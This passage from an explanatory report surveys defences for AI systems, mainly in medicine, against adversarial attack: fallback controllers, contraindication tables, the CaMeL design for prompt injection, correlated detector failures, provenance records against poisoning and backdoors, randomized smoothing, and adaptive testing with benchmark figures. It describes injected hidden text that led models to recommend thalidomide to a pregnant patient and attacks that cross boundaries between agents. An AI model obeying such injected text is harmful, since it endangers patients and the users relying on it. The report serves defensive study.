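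That condition is the main limit of the design. If both controllers rely on the same camera, an attacker who deceives the camera defeats both, so the simple controller needs its own sensor, which costs money. An attacker can also trigger the switch on purpose, as the man in Denver does with his cones, so stopping has to be acceptable to the people it affects. Simplex also needs a simple controller that works. Engineers can write one for a brake or a valve, but nobody can write a short, verified program that recognises a tumour. For a cancer detector, the nearest equivalent is a radiologist who reads the scan before seeing the software's answer.

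*3D Guard-Layer* (Kurshan, Xie and Franzon, 2025) proposes a hardware version for AI in vehicles, medical devices and drones. A separate layer of circuits, stacked on the main AI chip, would monitor the chip's behaviour, temperature and activity. If it detected an attack, "shadow" AI models in the layer would take over. Unlike Sha's backup, these models would keep learning about new attacks and exchange information with systems in the cloud. That might help them recognise more attacks, but it would make them harder to verify. Both the learning and the cloud connection would also give an attacker a way to reach them.

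### Limit the worst outcome with fixed checks

Hidden text led three leading models to recommend thalidomide to a simulated pregnant patient. Better training may make this rarer, but an attacker needs only one wording that works. A fixed check outside the model can limit the harm even if the attack goes undetected. Before a prescription goes through, an ordinary program looks up the drug's contraindications (conditions in which a patient must not take it) in a table and compares them with the patient's record. If the table lists pregnancy as a contraindication for thalidomide and the record shows that the patient is pregnant, the program blocks the order, however the attack is worded.

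A contraindication table blocks only the combinations it contains, whereas the knowledge-graph check on poisoned models flagged every statement it couldn't confirm. The table gives fewer false alarms but misses any danger that nobody has listed, so it is suitable for preventing the worst outcomes but not for judging whether advice is good. Similarly, a program that rejects more than 4 grams of paracetamol a day for an adult can't determine whether 3 grams is right for a particular patient, but it caps the dose an attacker can get past it.

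An attacker who can delete the pregnancy from the record defeats the check, so the program should treat a blank entry as unknown and ask. The check works best in a hospital's ordering system, where every drug comes from a fixed list. In a chatbot's answer, the program would have to find drug names in free text and might miss a misspelt one. The check also can't detect an omission, such as a summary that leaves out a patient's kidney cancer. Hospitals should keep the table short, because doctors who see too many warnings learn to dismiss them.

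The best measurements of such checks come from AI agents, which carry out tasks such as sending emails and making payments. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) puts a trusted program between the agent and the outside world. The agent proposes an action, and a policy engine approves or rejects that exact request. Only the trusted program can carry out the action, and it first confirms that the request matches the approval. If the agent changes the recipient of an email after approval, the program does not send it.

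Ma and Schmid tested this on AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with planted attacks. The attack success rate fell from 31.5 to 0.6 percent, but the share of tasks the agent completed without attacks also fell, from 70.1 to 60.8 percent. The system also keeps sensitive data away from the model, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the check. The model tested, GPT-4o-mini, is small and old. Ma and Schmid acknowledge that a policy that is too coarse can still allow wrong actions.

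### Use safeguards that fail differently

Suppose two detectors each miss 1 percent of dangerous inputs by chance. If their misses are independent, both miss the same input with probability 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01 percent. Now suppose an attacker crafts inputs that always get past the first detector, and 60 percent of these also get past the second. Together, the detectors miss 60 percent of the attacks.

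| Dangerous inputs | First detector misses | Second misses what the first missed | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance, independent misses | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Crafted against the first detector | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| Tested in private, keeping those that beat both | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The pair is 6,000 times as likely to miss an input in the second row as one in the first, although both detectors have the error rates their makers measured. This is a common-cause failure, caused by something the two detectors share, such as similar training data. A buyer who wants to know how much protection a second safeguard adds should therefore ask how often it fails on inputs made to beat the first one, rather than rely on its overall error rate.

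In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of redundant check for agents that operate a computer through its screen. One compared the screenshot with the web page's code, and the other asked a second AI model to confirm what the first had seen. They had reason to expect the second check to help, because earlier research had found that attacks on one such model often fail on another. Yet they got past both checks, even when they set the second to tolerate many false alarms to improve security.

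Giving one model several kinds of input doesn't guarantee that they will act as independent checks. Vassilev and colleagues report that a model that combines, for example, images and text can still fail when an attacker alters only one, unless its developers train it to use the other. Researchers have also found efficient ways to attack several kinds of input at once.

Safeguards are less likely to fail together if an attacker needs a different kind of access to defeat each one. A fake speed-limit sign fools a car's camera but doesn't change its digital map. An altered scan can mislead both the software and the radiologist, but it no longer matches the signature the scanner created. Each added safeguard also causes its own false alarms, as the second shutoff valve did on the pipeline.

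### Treat outside content as data, never as instruction

Language models can't reliably tell instructions from data, so CaMeL uses ordinary software around the model to keep the two separate. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Edoardo Debenedetti, Florian Tramèr and colleagues, presents the design.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about a meeting:

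1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the address and sends the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program line by line and fetches the email.
3. A "quarantined" model reads the email and returns an address. It can't use any tools, so an instruction hidden in the email can't make it send anything.
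4. The interpreter labels the address with where it came from and who may see it. Anything the program derives from the address inherits the label.
5. Before the program sends the reminder, the interpreter compares the label with a security policy. If the policy allows only trusted recipients and this address isn't one, the interpreter refuses or asks the user.

The first three steps protect the plan, because the privileged model has finished writing it before any outside text arrives. Willison proposed this two-model arrangement in 2023. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out that hidden text could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The labels and policies in the last two steps guard against this.

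#### How well CaMeL works and what it costs

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as stopping nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while completing about as many tasks as an unprotected agent. A later test suggests that these results depend on whether CaMeL's policies are on. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With its policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed only 18 of 48 ordinary tasks, because the policies were so strict that they made many of the tasks impossible. With the policies off, it completed about twice as many, but some attacks succeeded.

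In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested systems in which one AI agent delegates work to others. They adapted AgentDojo for such systems and ran 949 attacked tasks on each of five models, with CaMeL's policies turned off. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | CaMeL extended across agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
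| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

When CaMeL protected each agent individually, all the attacks that got past it did so at the boundary between two agents. The first agent handled a piece of text as untrusted data, but passed it on in a message that the second agent treated as its user's instructions. The extended version of CaMeL sends instructions and data through separate channels. A hospital that connects several protected agents therefore needs to protect the messages between them as well.

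GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the benchmark without CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that newer models no longer need it. They note that the benchmark's attacks may not represent what an adaptive attacker could do, and that in large-scale adaptive testing, attacks succeeded against every leading model tested.

The protection seems to reduce task completion less for stronger models, which are better at writing a complete plan for data they haven't seen. On a separate set of industrial tasks, CaMeL on each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Extending it across agents lowered the share for those two by less than one additional point.

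CaMeL also uses more computing. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that it used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an unprotected agent on the median task. Planning ahead is harder for agents that work through a computer screen, because the plan has to cover whatever might appear on it. Foerster and colleagues' version for such agents used 1.88 times the tokens and kept at most 57 percent of the performance of leading models.

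#### False data and missing actions

CaMeL was built to stop hidden instructions, and it is less effective when an attacker falsifies the data that a legitimate plan relies on. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that such attacks succeeded 23.1 percent of the time against CaMeL's normal mode and never against its strict mode, which also tracks indirect influence, such as an untrusted value that determines which step comes next.

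This limit is serious for medical advice. CaMeL could prevent a false note in a patient's record from triggering an order or causing the record to be sent to a stranger. But a system that recommends treatment has to base its recommendations partly on the record, and the quarantined model may treat the note as true. The defence that checks a record's judgements against its findings addresses that problem. Neither defence helps when the findings themselves are false, as the families' answers were in Colombia. In that case, the scoring formula has to allow for manipulation.

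An attacker may also want the system to do nothing. CaMeL's policies control whether an action may go ahead, but they can't easily require one to happen. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of the whole plan before any of it runs. The plan is translated into a diagram of every route it could take, and a conventional program tests each route against rules such as "get approval before isolating the infected computer". A rule can also require an action, such as "isolate the infected computer at some point", which defends against missed demands. If a route breaks a rule, the privileged model has to revise the plan.

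In a simulated security office, this check caught all seven unsafe plans that the researchers wrote, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose six of the seven to break rules that CaMeL can't express, so the result shows what the method can check but not how often attackers would produce such plans. The new check also can't replace CaMeL's own, because six of the 28 security policies the researchers tried to translate depended at least partly on facts known only while the plan is running.

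### Trace where data and models came from

A designer who expects poisoning can't rely on finding it by inspection. Vassilev and colleagues report that filters for training data work best when the poison makes up a fairly large share of the data and are less effective against stealthy attacks. Researchers have proved that no general defence is possible against some attacks that target a chosen group of cases. Others have shown in theory that an attacker could plant a backdoor that no test would reveal.

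Provenance records, which show where data or a model came from and who has changed it, are useful even when poisoned data initially goes undetected. A developer can store the source, date and hash of every dataset, and sign the finished model so that a hospital can confirm it has the one the developer released. The hospital should also record which version of the model was used for each patient. If a source later turns out to be poisoned, the developer can find the models trained on it, and the hospital can contact the patients for whom those models were used.

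The record has to cover the exact version in use. Developers often compress a model so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which a model appeared harmless in its full version but became harmful after compression by a widely used method. A hospital that tests only the original could therefore miss harmful behavior in the compressed version it installs.

Accurate provenance records don't guarantee that data is true. If an adversary publishes false medical articles on a website, the records will correctly list that website as the source. Developers could give more weight to sources with editors, but they would lose much of the text that makes their models capable. Keeping records is much easier for a hospital's own scans than for the trillions of tokens used to train a large model, so hospitals should start with the data they use for fine-tuning and the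 documents their models retrieve.

### Prove what can be proved

Testing shows only that the tested inputs didn't defeat the system, and an attacker will try others. A proof covers every input of a certain kind, including those nobody has thought of.

For image classifiers, the best-known method is randomized smoothing, which takes a vote among many noisy copies of an image. If an attacker's alteration is small compared with the noise, the noisy copies of the altered image look almost the same as those of the original, so the vote can shift only slightly. The answer can't change as long as the total alteration is smaller than

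R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The classifier gives the leading answer for a share pA of the noisy copies and the runner-up for a share pB. A developer estimates both shares from a large sample, using a cautiously low value for pA and a cautiously high one for pB. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. The total alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel.

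With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01,

R ≈ 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33) ≈ 1.16.

In the earlier example of a mole photographed in 10,000 pixels, the attacker changed every pixel by 0.01. The total change is √(10,000 × 0.01²) = 1, which is below the guaranteed limit of 1.16, so that attack could not change the smoothed classifier's answer. But turning just two pixels from black to white gives √2 ≈ 1.41, which is outside the guarantee. A patch on a photograph, a sticker on a traffic sign or a tumour inserted into a scan changes far more than that. The guarantee depends on the total change in brightness, so it covers faint alterations but not large, visible ones.

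Even the protection against faint changes shrinks as images get larger. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 brightness values. Changing every value by 0.003, less than one step on the 256-level scale of an ordinary image file, produces an alteration with a Euclidean norm of 1.16.

More noise doesn't necessarily help. If a developer doubles σ to 1 and the noise hides so much detail that pA falls to 0.8 and pB rises to 0.2, R falls to about 0.84. Noise can also hide a small tumour, and the proof guarantees only that the answer will stay the same, not that it is correct. Running the classifier on many copies of every scan also takes time.

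Another approach, formal verification, uses logic to prove properties of the network itself. Vassilev and colleagues consider it promising but note that it requires a lot of computation, scales poorly to large networks and supports only some of the operations that networks use.

It is usually easier to prove something about the small programs around a model than about the model itself. Engineers can verify Sha's simple controller or a contraindication table completely. After finding that CaMeL's tracking could leak secrets in some cases, Garby and colleagues wrote an alternative with machine-checked proofs that its labels follow data correctly. Only two attacks succeeded in 1,296 attacked runs on banking tasks. In both, the user had told the agent to make whatever payment a file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file. The agent's plan had declared the file's contents trustworthy.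 The proofs allow such declarations, and no proof about software can establish that a user was right to trust a file.

### Test against an attacker who adapts

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported that many published defences for language models failed against adaptive attacks.

*AutoDojo* (2026) compares a fixed set of attacks with newly generated ones. When a filter called PIGuard protected the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro, the fixed attacks never succeeded, but the generated ones succeeded 8.2 percent of the time overall and 13.2 percent on banking tasks. The filter also cut the share of ordinary tasks the model completed from 89.5 to 54.4 percent.

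A defence that stops almost every attempt may still fail against a persistent attacker. Willison writes that in application security "99% is a failing grade", because attackers look for the remaining 1 percent. If each attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts works is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. A useful test report therefore includes the number of attempts, what the testers knew about the defence, and how the system performed on ordinary work. The operator should repeat the test whenever the model or the defence changes.

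Such tests need skilled people, and they can't prove that a system is safe. Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if a language model has any chance of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompt will trigger that behaviour. They still recommend testing, because it can block many routes of attack and make the rest take more effort than most adversaries will put in. To guard against the remaining attacks, the operator needs to limit what the system can do.

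### Whether ordinary failures deserve the money more

These safeguards reduce accuracy, slow systems down and cost money. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that safeguards can make AI agents less useful or more expensive to run. Ordinary failures, however, are certain to happen. The AI assistant in the Kenyan clinics sometimes gave harmful recommendations when nobody was attacking it, whereas nobody has documented an attack on a clinical imaging model. A clinic with a small budget might save more patients by correcting everyday mistakes than by preparing for an attack that may never happen.

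The objection is strong against defences that help only under attack, such as randomized smoothing, but much weaker against defences that also help with ordinary faults. A contraindication table blocks a dangerous prescription whether it came from an attacker, a misprint or a model error. A separate emergency brake still works when the driving software crashes, and a record of model versions helps a hospital trace the patients affected by any faulty update. These measures may be worth having even if no attack ever occurs.

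The cost also depends heavily on the choice of defence. *CT0* (2026) compares several guards for AI agents on 32 ordinary tasks and 64 attacked ones:

| | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 16 of 64 | 23 of 32 |
| First guard model | 4 of 64 | 13 of 32 |
| Second guard model | 2 of 64 | 22 of 32 |

The first guard model prevented 12 successful attacks in 64 attempts and left ten more of the 32 ordinary tasks unfinished. The second prevented 14 and left one more unfinished. If 1 percent of 10,000 tasks came under attack, the first guard would prevent about 19 successful attacks and leave about 3,094 more ordinary tasks unfinished. It would be worth using only if a successful attack did at least 165 times as much harm as an unfinished task. For the second guard, the threshold is about 14 times. A successful attack on an assistant that schedules meetings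 might not do even 14 times as much harm, whereas an attack on one that orders drugs could easily do more than 165 times as much, provided that a person completes the orders the assistant leaves unfinished.

These counts are small. The attacks also came from a fixed set, and an adaptive attacker would probably make both guards look worse. The 1 percent figure is a guess. An operator who can't justify an expensive guard today can still install it, test it and leave it switched off until attacks begin, as long as somebody is watching for them.
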